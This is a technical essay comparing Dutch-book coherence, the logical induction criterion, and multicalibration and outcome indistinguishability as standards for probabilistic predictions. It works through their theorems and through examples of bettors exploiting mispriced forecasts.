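**Exclusive and exhaustive sentences.** Suppose the axioms prove, for each input n, that a slow program outputs exactly one of 0, 1 and 2. Then the sum of the agent's prices on day n for the three sentences "the output on input n is 0", "the output on input n is 1" and "the output on input n is 2" converges to 1 as n grows. If the sum rose above 1.01 infinitely often, a trader could sell one share of each sentence every time, wait for the proof that exactly one of them pays, and keep more than 0.01.

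The same holds for any fixed number of sequences, provided that a program can write the sentences in polynomial time and the axioms prove that exactly one sentence in each set is true. It also holds for more complicated constraints. For example, if exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the agent learns to set prices that add up to about 3, even when it can't tell which three are true. These are long-run results and don't bound the error in the sum on any particular day.

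**Recurring unbiasedness.** Suppose the axioms settle every sentence in a sequence, and let tᵢ be 1 if the ith sentence is provable and 0 if it is refutable. Let Pᵢ be the agent's price for that sentence on day i. A weighting gives each day a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. An efficient procedure must generate them, and they may depend continuously on the prices so far. The bias up to day n is

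Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where both sums run over the first n days. With all weights equal to 1, this is the difference between the average price and the frequency of truth. With weights that pick out days when the price is between 0.7 and 0.8 (with blurred edges, to keep them continuous), it tests calibration at those prices.

Under these conditions, the bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. It may not converge, because sentences can come in groups that are all true or all false together. Suppose the groups contain 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on sentences, and each group's truth depends on whether a different remote digit of π is even. An agent that can't predict the digits should price every sentence at 0.5. By the end of each large group, that group makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, so the frequency of truth is either above about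 0.9 or below about 0.1. The bias of these sensible prices therefore keeps swinging between positive and negative, and is near 0 only as it crosses from one to the other.

**Unbiasedness from feedback.** The bias does converge to 0 if the agent has time to learn how each sentence with positive weight turned out before it prices the next one. The weights may be positive only on sentences numbered f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, where f is strictly increasing, f(n) is greater than n, and computing f(n) takes time polynomial in f(n). Settling sentence f(n) must take a number of steps at most proportional to f(n + 1). The other conditions are the same as before. In the example with the groups, this excludes weightings that put positive weight on a million sentences before anyone has settled the digit they all depend on.

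**Pseudorandom frequencies.** Suppose again that the axioms settle every sentence, and that under every allowed weighting the weighted frequency of truth converges to the same number p. No efficient procedure can then pick out a part of the sequence where the sentences are true more often than elsewhere, and the agent's price for the nth sentence on day n converges to p. Nobody has proved that the remote digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, but if they are, as Garrabrant and colleagues assume, the agent learns to price "digit number Ack(n, n) is a 7" at 0.1. A stronger version of the theorem ignores weightings that put too much weight on sentences before they are settled. It covers the groups, and under it the agent prices each sentence in them at about 0.5.

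This requirement recovers Good's price of 1/10. It also rules out pricing "this digit is a 7" at 0.9 for every remote digit, which his and Hacking's relaxed standards allow. A trader could sell one share at 0.9, wait until the digit is settled, and then sell a share on the next digit. If one digit in ten is a 7, the trader gains 0.8 per share on average, so its total gain has no limit.

### The case for restricting the bettors

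Garrabrant and colleagues think the Dutch-book argument goes wrong by placing no limit on what the bettor can know. They credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that a bettor can make a Dutch book against an agent by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't. Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker condition, and Garrabrant and colleagues see their own as continuing that project.

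*Logical Induction* supports restricting the bettors by showing how much follows from it. The paper lists seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about unsettled logical questions. Its algorithm was designed to have only two of them, that a program can carry it out and that nobody can exploit it in practice. Ten others then followed, including calibration, coherence in the limit and trust in one's own future beliefs. The argument has the same form as the one for probability theory in which many sensible rules follow from the single requirement to avoid Dutch books. It is somewhat persuasive because the properties came from many authors who had different theories in mind. No method could have all seventeen, since some of them are incompatible.

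"Logical Induction" also acknowledges its algorithm's shortcomings. The algorithm wastes computation and doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about. Its good properties hold only in the limit, or after a time for which no useful bound exists. The paper calls the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compares it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no program can carry out but that has influenced practical ones. The paper also accepts that people can reasonably disagree about how well the algorithm achieves properties that it has only in the limit.

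### Ruining the 23rd day

One of their theorems shows how much this last concession matters. If two sequences of price lists differ on only finitely many days, either both satisfy the criterion or neither does. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under finite perturbations. In their example, an agent that satisfies the criterion still satisfies it if, on day 23, it sets the price of every sentence to 0, including every theorem it has seen.

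Suppose the altered price lists are finite and a trader could exploit the altered prices. We could write those lists into its program, so that on all other days it behaves as if the altered prices had been real, and run it against the original prices. Its trades on the altered days involve a fixed number of shares, so its net worth differs from before by at most a fixed amount, and it still gains without limit.

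A Dutch book on a given day therefore doesn't violate the criterion. An agent could repeat the prices in the election example, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, on each of its first thousand days. A trader that placed the three bets once a day would gain 100 with certainty, but the agent would still satisfy the criterion if its prices were good from then on. A finite record of prices can't show whether an agent satisfies the criterion.

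*Logical Induction* objects that coherence in the limit hardly constrains beliefs at any given moment. The same objection therefore applies to the paper's own criterion, which hardly constrains beliefs on any finite set of days. The two standards differ over infinitely many days. Suppose that each day brings a new program to think about, and that the programs take longer and longer to run. An agent that is merely coherent in the limit can be certain of two incompatible outputs for every new program, as long as it corrects each mistake once the program has run. An agent that satisfies the logical induction criterion can do this on only finitely many days, but the criterion doesn't limit how many.

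## The view that predictions should pass every efficient test

The logical induction criterion constrains prices only in the long run, so no finite record of prices can violate it. Multiaccuracy, multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability apply to a single predictor. Each standard fixes a population, a class of tests and a tolerance, and anyone with enough outcomes can check whether the predictor passes a given test. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration came before outcome indistinguishability and were introduced to address a problem about fair lending.

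### Lazy algorithms and lucky borrowers

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues asked how an algorithm could discriminate even when its data are sound. For example, a lender may charge everyone in a poor community the average rate because it earns more by learning to tell good borrowers from bad ones in places where more people can repay.

Earlier work on fairness required calibration within a few large groups, such as those defined by race or gender. This doesn't help people within those groups for whom the algorithm predicts poorly, and calibration on every subset of the population isn't achievable.

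Hébert-Johnson and colleagues look for a rule in between by imagining an auditor who sees the outcomes and finds a set of borrowers who did better than the algorithm predicted. The algorithm may have missed their promise, or they may have been lucky. To tell these cases apart, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider only groups that someone could have identified efficiently beforehand. A group chosen at random typically has no description much shorter than a list of its members, so nobody could have known that it would do well.

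The test class is therefore a collection of groups, each with an efficient procedure that decides who belongs to it. It might contain every group defined by a combination of four attributes, or every group that some circuit of size 10,000 can recognise. The groups may overlap and need not involve race, gender or any other sensitive attribute.

A rival rule called balance requires the average prediction to be the same in every group among people who repaid, and likewise among those who didn't. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues object to it by adding a second city to their rain example, where the forecaster gives each of the ten days a 0.2 chance of rain and it rains on two. The forecasts for both cities could hardly have been better, but they violate balance, because the forecast on dry days was 0.8 in the first city and 0.2 in the second. The true rates are calibrated on every group but will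 usually violate balance. That seems a good reason to prefer calibration as a standard for beliefs, whatever its merits as a standard for justice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that a society may want to correct for past discrimination. Multicalibration doesn't do that, and it also gives little protection if the records are poor. If they show only whether someone belongs to the community, the best available prediction for each member is the community's average.

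### The definitions

Let r(x) be the true rate for case x, p(x) the prediction, and C the class of groups. The predictor is multiaccurate on C with tolerance α if, for every group S in C,

|E[p(x) | x in S] − E[r(x) | x in S]| ≤ α.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call this condition accuracy in expectation. The predictor that gave 0.5 to everyone when two groups had rates of 0.7 and 0.3 is wrong by 0.2 on average in each group. It already fails this condition at any tolerance below 0.2 if C contains either group.

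Multiaccuracy misses errors that cancel out. Suppose everyone in a population has a true rate of 0.5, and the predictor assigns a probability of 1 to a random half and 0 to the rest. The average prediction is about right on every large group that a simple procedure can pick out. But the predictor gives opposite predictions to people with the same true rate. If its predictions are used as ticket prices, someone who sees them can sell tickets at 1, buy tickets at 0, and gain 0.5 per ticket on average.

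Multicalibration closes this gap by requiring calibration within every group. With tolerance α, it requires that for every group S in C and every value v that the predictor uses in S,

|E[r(x) | x in S and p(x) = v] − v| ≤ α.

The requirement exempts rare values, because a handful of cases is too few to estimate a rate accurately. If the predictor uses k different values in the group S, the requirement covers only values assigned to at least a fraction α/k of the group. The exempt values together account for at most a fraction α of the group.

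The condition compares the error at each predicted value with the number of people who receive that value. A condition that used the whole population instead would be easier to work with, but a predictor could then pass by guessing. With α = 0.05, it could give each person one of 20 values at random. About 5% of the population would receive each value, so the error at any value would be at most about 0.05 of the population, even if every prediction there were completely wrong.

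Both definitions refer to true rates, which nobody observes, but this matters little for large groups. If a group contains 10,000 cases with independent outcomes, the probability is less than one in a thousand that the share of cases in which the event happens differs from the average true rate by more than 0.02.

Multicalibration is multiaccuracy on a finer class of groups. For each S in C and each value v, this class contains the group of members of S whose prediction is v. These groups depend on the predictor, so changing its predictions also changes the groups on which the predictions must be accurate.

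### The medical board

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates each patient's chance of surviving for five years after a treatment. The board reads patients' files, in which the outcomes are either all real or all simulated from the program's estimates. If the program gives a patient 0.7, the simulated outcome is "survived" with probability 0.7. The program passes if the board can't tell whether the outcomes are real or simulated.

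Formally, let y be the real outcome of case x, and let ỹ be a simulated outcome, which is 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability with tolerance ε if every distinguisher D in the test class has

|P[D(x, y) = 1] − P[D(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

The cases in the real and simulated data come from the same population, so a distinguisher can detect the simulation only through the outcomes. Distinguishers may also have some access to the predictor, and Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access.

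| Level | What the distinguisher has besides the case and the outcome |
| --- | --- |
| No-access | Nothing |
| Sample-access | The prediction for that case |
| Oracle-access | The prediction for any case it asks about |
| Code-access | The complete description of the circuit that computes the predictions |

At the no-access level, the board sees only files and outcomes. With oracle access, it could ask how the program rates similar patients whose files aren't in the sample. With code access, it could study how the program works. The levels grow stricter because each kind of distinguisher can do whatever the kinds with less access can do. A sample-access distinguisher can ignore the prediction, an oracle-access one can query the program on the case it is given, and a code-access one can run the program. Dwork and colleagues let the size of a code-access distinguisher grow with the length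 of the program's description, because otherwise it might be too small to run the program. The top two levels can require predictors far more complex than the distinguishers.

The limit on computing power matters even at the lowest level. One distinguisher could answer 1 if the event occurred and the case belongs to the group where r(x) is greater than p(x), and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is the average of r(x) − p(x) over all cases, with those outside the group counted as 0. A second distinguisher could do the same for the group where r(x) is less than p(x). If neither advantage exceeds ε, the average distance between p(x) and r(x) is at most 2ε. If the class contained a distinguisher for every possible group, only predictors close to the truth would therefore pass. But usually no efficient procedure can recognise these two groups, because that requires knowing where the true rates lie above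 or below the predictions.

A board might also read m files at once. Dwork and colleagues show that this increases its advantage by at most a factor of m, if distinguishers can query the predictor and study real cases beforehand. Suppose a board reading 100 files has an advantage of 0.5. We can replace the real outcomes with simulated ones, one file at a time. The board's frequency of answering 1 changes by 0.5 over the 100 steps, so at least one step changes it by 0.005 or more. A distinguisher for single files can then put its file in that position, fill the other 99 positions as they were at that step, and give the board's answer.

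### From groups to distinguishers and back

Outcome indistinguishability at the two lower levels turns out to be nearly the same standard as multiaccuracy and multicalibration. To see why, take one case x and a no-access distinguisher D. The distinguisher answers D(x, 1) if the event occurs and D(x, 0) if it doesn't. Real outcomes are 1 with probability r(x) and simulated ones with probability p(x), so the probability that D answers 1 differs between them by

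(r(x) − p(x)) · (D(x, 1) − D(x, 0)).

The advantage of D is the absolute value of this product's average over the population. The second factor is 1, −1 or 0, and it works like a bettor's stake. The bettor buys a ticket on a case (1) if D answers 1 only when the event occurs, sells a ticket (−1) if D answers 1 only when the event doesn't occur, and stays out (0) if the outcome doesn't change D's answer. The advantage is the size of the bettor's average profit or loss.

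For each group S, let the distinguisher D answer 1 exactly when x is in S and the event occurred. The advantage of D is then the predictor's average error on S multiplied by S's share of the population. Suppose every group in the class makes up at least a share γ of the population. If no such distinguisher has an advantage above αγ, the predictor's average error on every group is at most α, so the predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance α.

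Each distinguisher D defines two groups of cases, those where D(x, 1) = 1 and those where D(x, 0) = 1. The advantage of D is at most the sum of the predictor's average errors on these two groups. If the predictor is multiaccurate on all such groups with tolerance ε/2, no distinguisher has an advantage above ε.

Sample-access distinguishers also see the prediction, and they correspond to multicalibration in the same way. Dwork and colleagues first round the predictions to m values so that each value has enough cases. For each group S and value v, let the distinguisher D output 1 when x is in S, the event occurred and the prediction is v. D's advantage is the calibration error at v within S, multiplied by the share of the population that is in S and receives v. Multicalibration covers only values that at least a fraction α/m of the group receives, so this share is at least αγ/m. An advantage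 of at most α²γ/m therefore keeps the calibration error within α.

In the opposite direction, each distinguisher D gives 2m groups, one for each value v and outcome b, containing the cases where D answers 1 on seeing b and v. Only the cases in each group that receive the prediction v matter. For either outcome, the values that multicalibration covers contribute at most α to the advantage, since the error there is at most α and the population shares sum to at most 1. The exempt values also contribute at most α, because few cases receive them. The total over both outcomes is at most 4α, so multicalibration with tolerance ε/4 implies sample-access indistinguishability with tolerance ε.

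The translation hardly changes the amount of computation. Deciding whether x is in one of these groups takes a single run of D, and running a distinguisher built from S takes little more computation than deciding whether x is in S. Efficient groups therefore correspond to efficient distinguishers.

### What the translation costs

The drawback is a loss of accuracy. The last column below uses a target of 0.05, groups that each contain at least 1% of the population, and 20 possible predictions.

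| To guarantee | It is enough to have | Tolerance needed for 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiaccuracy within α | No-access indistinguishability within αγ | 0.0005 |
| No-access indistinguishability within ε | Multiaccuracy within ε/2 | 0.025 |
| Multicalibration within α | Sample-access indistinguishability within α²γ/m | 0.00000125 |
| Sample-access indistinguishability within ε | Multicalibration within ε/4 | 0.0125 |

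Converting a guarantee about groups into one about distinguishers weakens it by a factor of 2 or 4 at most, but the reverse conversion can weaken it much more, because a distinguisher's advantage is an average over the whole population. If a predictor is wrong by 0.5 on every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population, that group's distinguisher has an advantage of only 0.005. Anyone who cares about small groups, as in the lending example, should therefore state the tolerance in terms of groups.

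*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that falls between the two. A predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance ε if, for each group, no distinguisher given only the outcome, the prediction and whether the case is in the group has an advantage above ε. These distinguishers may use unlimited computation, so the only efficiency limit is on recognising the group. If the class contains the complement of each of its groups, the original definition with tolerance ε implies the new one with tolerance 4ε. The new one with tolerance ε implies the original with tolerance equal to the cube root of ε, so a tolerance of 0.000001 becomes 0.01.

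Their paper also has an example in which large errors on small groups go undetected. In a version of it, there are 100 towns, numbered 1 to 100, each with 100 borrowers, also numbered 1 to 100. In town k, borrowers 1 to k always repay and the others never do. The predictor gives everyone in town k a probability of repaying of k/100, which is the town's repayment rate. The test class contains 100 groups, each made up of the borrowers in one town who repay. Each group has at most 1% of the population, and none gives a distinguisher an advantage above 0.005. The predictor is therefore multicalibrated in the new sense with tolerance 0.005. Yet 5,050 of the 10,000 borrowers belong to one of the groups and are certain to repay, and the predictor gives them an average probability of only about 0.67.

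Dwork, Lin and colleagues define strict multicalibration to exclude such predictors. It requires most prices to be right for all groups at once, whereas ordinary multicalibration only requires each group to find most prices right. They consider ordinary multicalibration a poor certificate of fairness for this reason. We measure violations of the strict version by taking the best distinguisher for each price and averaging their advantages over the population, which gives about 0.33 for the towns. Rounding the predictions to a few values makes any multicalibrated predictor strictly multicalibrated, but it multiplies the tolerance by the number of values and adds a rounding error.

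### A model nobody can refute

We can ask whether a world in which a patient's chance of survival was 0.7 would look any different from ours, even though we can't check whether it was "really" 0.7. Dwork and colleagues argue that if a predictor passes every test in a chosen class, even a sceptical scientist who doubts that any simple model can capture Nature cannot use those tests to refute it from observations. They prove that such a predictor exists whatever the true rates are, and that its size depends on the tests and the tolerance, not on how complicated Nature is.

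They compare this result with pseudorandom generators, in which a deterministic procedure replaces true randomness. Here, Nature may follow enormously complex deterministic laws, and a simple random model is good enough for efficient observers.

The claim that nobody can refute the model depends on the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 allows a distinguisher to have an advantage of 0.01. On 100,000 files, that distinguisher answers 1 about 1,000 times more, or fewer, on real outcomes than on simulated ones, while chance alone typically shifts the count by no more than about 160. Someone with that many files can easily refute the model, so the tolerance has to shrink as the number of observations grows.

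Dwork and colleagues also warn that an indistinguishable predictor may be far from the true rates. The pseudorandom bits are an extreme case, since a prediction of 0.5 passes every efficient test but is off by 0.5 on every bit. Dwork and colleagues describe this as learning an incorrect model whose faults no efficient inspection can detect. The true rates pass every test too, so passing doesn't single out one set of probabilities.

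An incomplete record can have the same effect as limited computing power. Dwork and colleagues point out that a person's genome identifies them uniquely, unless they have an identical twin, but doesn't show whether they can repay a loan. A predictor that sees only genomes could pass every test based on genomes, however powerful, and fail once someone adds income to the records. A person may be able to add such information easily even if no computation could have derived it from the old record. One can then correct the predictor further, using the richer records and a larger class of distinguishers. Dwork and colleagues prove that these corrections can't go on forever, because each significant one brings the predictions measurably closer to the true rates.

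This answers part of the worry about distance from the truth, since errors can be corrected when a new test detects them. But the correction doesn't help an individual whose price was wrong in the meantime, and an agent with a limited test class cannot know which of its prices would change under a new test.

### Tests and distinguishers

Forecasting researchers were testing predictions decades before outcome indistinguishability was introduced. In the early 1980s, the statistician Philip Dawid proposed that forecasts should at least be calibrated, and others later required calibration on many sets of days at once, such as odd-numbered days or days after a long spell of rain. Dwork and colleagues give "test" and "distinguisher" different meanings, though work on pseudorandomness often uses them interchangeably.

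A sensible test must accept the true probabilities, whatever they are, since otherwise a forecaster could fail it despite being right. Calibration tests have this property. The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that for any test, some forecasting method passes at least as often as the true probabilities would in the worst case, meaning if they were the ones least likely to pass. The forecaster therefore only has to match that worst-case pass rate, not the pass rate of the actual probabilities.

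Outcome indistinguishability requires only that a distinguisher answer 1 equally often on real and simulated outcomes, and answering 1 more often can be a sign of failure. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a distinguisher that estimates the event rates in two groups and answers 0 with a probability equal to the difference between them. If the real rates are 0.7 and 0.3, it answers 1 about 60% of the time. If a predictor gives both groups 0.5, the distinguisher answers 1 nearly every time on the simulated outcomes, and this gap exposes the predictor. If answering 1 counted as passing a test, the predictor would be rewarded for ignoring a real difference between the groups. This makes the equivalence with multicalibration more surprising, because it replaces a collection of distinguishers, whose answers may not show whether a predictor is good, with a collection of calibration tests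 that the true rates always pass.

A stronger standard, which Dwork and colleagues call prediction indistinguishability, requires that a distinguisher shown a case, its real outcome y and a number q can't tell whether q is the true rate or the prediction. A simple distinguisher shows that this is usually too much to ask. It answers 0 with probability |y − q| and 1 otherwise. Suppose every true rate is 0 or 1, as with the pseudorandom bits. If q is the true rate, it equals the outcome, so the distinguisher always answers 1. If q is the prediction, the distinguisher answers 0 with probability equal to the distance between the prediction and the true rate. Its advantage is the average of that distance, so only a predictor close to the true rates can pass. For the predictor that predicts 0.5 for every pseudorandom bit, the advantage is 0.5, even though the distinguisher does almost no computation.

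This distinguisher loses its power if every true rate is 0.5, because it then outputs 0 half the time whatever number it is given. But the requirement is odd in any case, since nobody has the true rates to give to a distinguisher.

Prediction indistinguishability becomes achievable again if we allow only tests that nearly always accept when the outcomes are drawn from the probabilities the test is shown. Such a test accepts the true rates paired with real outcomes about as often as it accepts the predictions paired with simulated outcomes, so comparing either pair with the predictions and real outcomes gives almost the same result. Dwork and colleagues conclude that, for these tests, prediction indistinguishability and sample-access outcome indistinguishability are equivalent up to a factor of 3 in the tolerance.

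### Outcomes other than yes or no

Many predictions concern quantities, such as a borrower's income next year or how many years a patient will live. A single probability is enough to simulate a yes-or-no outcome, but a predicted average income isn't enough to simulate an income. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines several versions of outcome indistinguishability, which differ in how much the predictor must specify.

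In the most demanding version, generative indistinguishability, the predictor gives a complete probability distribution for every case, and the simulated outcome is drawn from that distribution. This can take a lot of computation. It takes less to choose a family of distributions in advance, such as the normal distributions, and predict only the mean and variance. But if real incomes are far from normal, some efficient distinguisher will be able to distinguish the simulated incomes from the real ones, whatever means and variances the predictor gives. For example, a normal distribution might give many people a substantial probability of a negative income.

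A predictor can also give the mean and variance of each outcome without claiming anything else about its distribution. *Beyond Bernoulli* defines two standards for such predictors. Existential indistinguishability requires that some complete model with the predicted means and variances fools all distinguishers at once. The weaker standard, oblivious indistinguishability, considers only distinguishers whose probability of answering 1 depends on the outcome's distribution only through its mean and variance, and different distinguishers may need different models to fool them.

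The equivalence with multicalibration still holds for oblivious distinguishers, but it needs an extra step for statistics such as the variance. Suppose half the members of a group are certain to earn 20,000 and the other half are certain to earn 40,000. Each person's income has a variance of 0, but the group's incomes have a standard deviation of 10,000. We can't check predicted variances against the spread of outcomes unless we first sort people by their predicted means to separate the two halves. Dwork, Kim and colleagues show that without this sorting, not even existential indistinguishability guarantees that predicted variances are close to the true ones.

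## What the exploiter must win under each standard

Dutch-book coherence and logical induction are both defined in terms of bettors, and outcome indistinguishability can be too, because every distinguisher corresponds to a bettor. The three standards differ mainly in what the bettor has to win.

### The distinguisher's stake

A distinguisher D bets like someone who buys b(x) = D(x, 1) − D(x, 0) tickets on each case x at the price p(x), or sells them if b(x) is negative. Its advantage is the size of this bettor's average profit or loss, which depends on the true rates r(x):

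advantage of D = |E[b(x) · (r(x) − p(x))]|.

The definition takes an absolute value because a bettor who reliably loses can win by reversing every bet. A predictor therefore satisfies outcome indistinguishability with tolerance ε exactly when no bettor in the class gains more than ε per case on average, with or without reversing every bet.

In the example with two equal groups, the true rates are 0.7 and 0.3, and the predictor gives everyone 0.5. Let D output 1 if the case is in the first group and the event occurs, or in the second group and the event doesn't occur. D outputs 1 on 70% of real files and 50% of simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.2. Its stake is 1 in the first group and −1 in the second, the same as the bettor who earned about 200 on 1,000 tickets.

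Any stake b between −1 and 1 can also be translated into a distinguisher that answers 1 with probability (1 + b)/2 if the event occurs and (1 − b)/2 if it doesn't. For example, buying 0.4 of a ticket becomes answering 1 with probability 0.7 if the event occurs and 0.3 if it doesn't. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) avoids this step by letting distinguishers answer with any real number and comparing their average answers. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) writes the multicalibration error as the profit of a seller with stakes between −1 and 1 who trades only when the price falls in one band.

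Bettors in prediction markets use the same formula. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) gives the expected profit before slippage as the stake times the gap between the true rate and the price. Slippage is the extra cost when a purchase moves the price. A predictor's prices don't react to purchases, so there is no slippage and the formula is exact.

### Three ways to win

| | Dutch-book coherence | Logical induction | Outcome indistinguishability |
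| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may bet | Anyone, with any amount of computation | Polynomial-time traders whose orders vary continuously with prices | Bettors in a chosen class, such as circuits of size 10,000 |
| What counts as winning | A sure gain of any size | Unlimited gain with limited possible losses | An average gain above ε per case |
| What the gain is measured against | Every possible outcome | Every world still plausible on the day | Real outcomes, averaged over the population |
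| When the guarantee holds | At once | Only in the long run | At once, for cases from the same population |

The Dutch-book bettor has unlimited computing power but must win whatever happens, so knowing which outcomes are likely doesn't help. Under multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability, the bettor only has to win on average, so it can use any regularity in the outcomes that the class of tests can detect.

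A sure gain can reveal an average error. Suppose two predictors price tickets on the same 1,000 cases, one at 0.6 and the other at 0.5, and each ticket pays 1 if its event occurs. A bettor can buy every ticket from the second predictor at 0.5, sell it to the first at 0.6, and keep 100 whatever happens. Each predictor may be coherent on its own, but together they lose 100. If 550 of the events occur, each loses 50, and with any other number one of them loses more. So at least one of them is off by 0.05 or more on average over these cases. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) uses this fact to show that if two forecasters keep giving different probabilities for the same events, enough outcomes will reveal that at least one of them is wrong.

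*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) applies a similar idea to a single predictor that answers several related questions about each case. The bettor never sees the outcomes and counts the profit on each case as if the worst possible outcome had occurred. If the prices take finitely many values, the largest average profit calculated this way equals the smallest calibration error consistent with the predictor's prices and the logical relations between the questions. The kind of calibration depends on what information the bettor may use when choosing stakes, and Kato compares these options to the access levels of outcome indistinguishability.

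One of Kato's examples has four equally common kinds of case, in which the prices of "A" and "not A" are 0 and 0.5, 1 and 0.5, 0 and 0.75, or 1 and 0.25. A bettor who must place the same bets on every case can't profit, because the average prices of "A" and "not A" are both 0.5, which is coherent. A bettor who sees both prices buys both tickets when they cost less than 1 together and sells both when they cost more. The sure gain per pair is 0.5 in the first two kinds of case and 0.25 in the others, an average of 3/16 per ticket.

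Now let the stake on each ticket depend only on that ticket's own price. The bettor can buy "A" at 0 and sell it at 1, buy "not A" at 0.75 and sell it at 0.25, and leave "not A" alone at 0.5. This bettor can't lose in the first two kinds of case and is certain to gain 0.25 in the other two, so the guaranteed gain averages 1/16 per ticket. Kato proves that no such bettor can guarantee more. So we know, without seeing any outcomes, that the predictor's calibration error is at least 1/16 if we compare each price with the frequency of its event, and at least 3/16 if we consider both prices together.

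These are only lower bounds. Prices that are coherent on every case earn this bettor nothing, however inaccurate they are.

### Passing one standard and failing another

Kato's theorem connects Dutch books with calibration. The comparisons with logical induction below are inferences from the definitions. None of the three standards implies either of the others.

Coherence doesn't imply outcome indistinguishability, because the desert forecaster is coherent and still loses almost 0.89 per ticket to a bettor who sees only the prices. Coherence doesn't imply the logical induction criterion either, because a coherent agent may price every sentence at 0 or 1 forever, which no logical inductor can do.

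A logical inductor can have any prices on finitely many days, including prices open to a Dutch book. If it prices every sentence at 0 for its first thousand days and half of the sentences from those days are true, buying a share of each earns 0.5 per share on average, so an audit of that period would also find a large advantage.

A predictor that gives 0.5 to every pseudorandom parity bit passes every efficient test, but it isn't coherent, because the published strings determine each bit. Showing that outcome indistinguishability doesn't imply the logical induction criterion takes a longer argument.

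### An edge that compounds

Suppose one new sentence arrives each day, 52% of the sentences are true, and no efficient procedure can pick out ones that are more likely to be true than the rest. An agent prices every sentence at 0.50. No efficient bettor earns more than 0.02 per sentence on average, so the prices pass with a tolerance of 0.02. But this agent isn't a logical inductor, because a logical inductor's prices would converge to 0.52 by the theorem about pseudorandom frequencies.

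A trader can exploit it by staking a fixed share of its capital. With 100 in hand, it spends 4 on eight tickets and has 104 if the sentence is true and 96 if it is false. If it stakes a share f each time, the logarithm of its capital grows on average by

0.52 · ln(1 + f) + 0.48 · ln(1 − f)

per round. This is largest at f = 0.04, where it is about 0.0008. Since ln 2 is about 0.693, the capital doubles about every 870 rounds. After 10,000 rounds the trader has typically multiplied its capital by about 3,000, and it has a chance of about 2% of being behind.

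The growth depends on the stake as well as the edge. A trader who stakes 8% each round has the same average profit per ticket, but its capital barely changes over the long run, and with larger stakes it shrinks towards nothing. The trader doesn't need to know the true rate exactly. If it believes the rate is 0.51, it will stake 2% and still double its capital about every 1,200 rounds. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* proves that certain betting strategies have a positive expected profit whenever the bettor's forecast scores better than the market price, even if that forecast is also wrong.

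The trader must limit its losses in every plausible world, so it must wait for each bet to settle before placing the next, or at least never stake more than it owns. It can then lose no more than its initial capital. If proofs take longer and longer to arrive, it bets less often and its capital grows more slowly, but still without limit.

Compounding isn't necessary. A trader who buys one ticket at a time and waits for each result also ends up with unlimited gains. Its losses along the way are almost certain to have a limit, but that limit can't be known in advance. The trader has about a one in five chance of being down by 10 at some point.

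An edge of the same average size can compound much faster if it is concentrated in a few cases. Suppose a predictor gives 0.5 to a recognisable 5% of cases whose true rate is 0.9, and is right about the rest. It also passes with a tolerance of 0.02, but a bettor can stake 80% of its capital whenever one of those cases comes up. The bettor's capital doubles about every 38 rounds, even though only about two of those rounds involve a bet. The tolerance alone is therefore a poor guide to how fast a bettor's capital can grow.

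A smaller tolerance slows the growth of the best trader's capital but does not stop it. When the price is near 0.5 and the error is δ, the capital doubles about every 0.35/δ² rounds, which is about 3,500 rounds for an error of 0.01 and 350,000 for an error of 0.001. To stop the growth, the errors have to shrink fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. If the error in round n is 0.1/√n, the capital grows roughly like n to the power 0.02, which has no limit but takes about 10¹⁵ rounds to double. If the error is 0.1/n, the typical total growth never exceeds about 3%.

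An agent can fail the logical induction criterion even if its losses would be negligible for longer than anyone could observe, and can satisfy it even after losing as much as possible for its first thousand days. Outcome indistinguishability with a fixed tolerance limits the average loss from the start but allows that loss to continue forever. It is the more useful guarantee for an agent that will make a known number of predictions, provided the tolerance suits that number.

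### Weightings and groups

Logical induction and multicalibration are most alike in what they require of averages. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an agent can cheat to look calibrated. Suppose it prices 100 sentences at 0.8 when it already knows that 50 of them are theorems, and 30 of the other 50 are true. Then 80 are true, so the prices are calibrated, but they are 0.2 too low for the theorems and 0.2 too high for the rest. Multicalibration rules this out if the test class contains the group of known theorems. Logical induction rules it out as a lasting pattern, using a weighting that is 1 on the known theorems and 0 on the rest.

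The bias under a weighting is the average profit per share of a trader who sells wᵢ shares of each sentence i, where wᵢ is the sentence's weight. Multicalibration also measures the error per member of the group, so the two quantities match.

Both ideas resemble an older criterion called computable calibration. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* reports that the work describing this criterion acknowledges that it has no practical use with finite data and speculates about a restricted version for finite samples that would be close to multicalibration.

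Multicalibration and logical induction have similar requirements but protect different groups. Multicalibration covers only groups that are large enough and that a fixed class of tests can recognise. For example, only 20 of the first million sentences have numbers that are powers of 2. If the agent is completely wrong about all 20, the error adds 0.00002 to a distinguisher's advantage, far below any practical tolerance. But a logical inductor's average error on these sentences can't stay away from 0 forever, because the weighting that picks them out is easy to compute and has infinite total weight. Logical induction also places no limit on the size of the rules that define its weightings, as long as they run in polynomial time, but it doesn't bound how long the errors can last.

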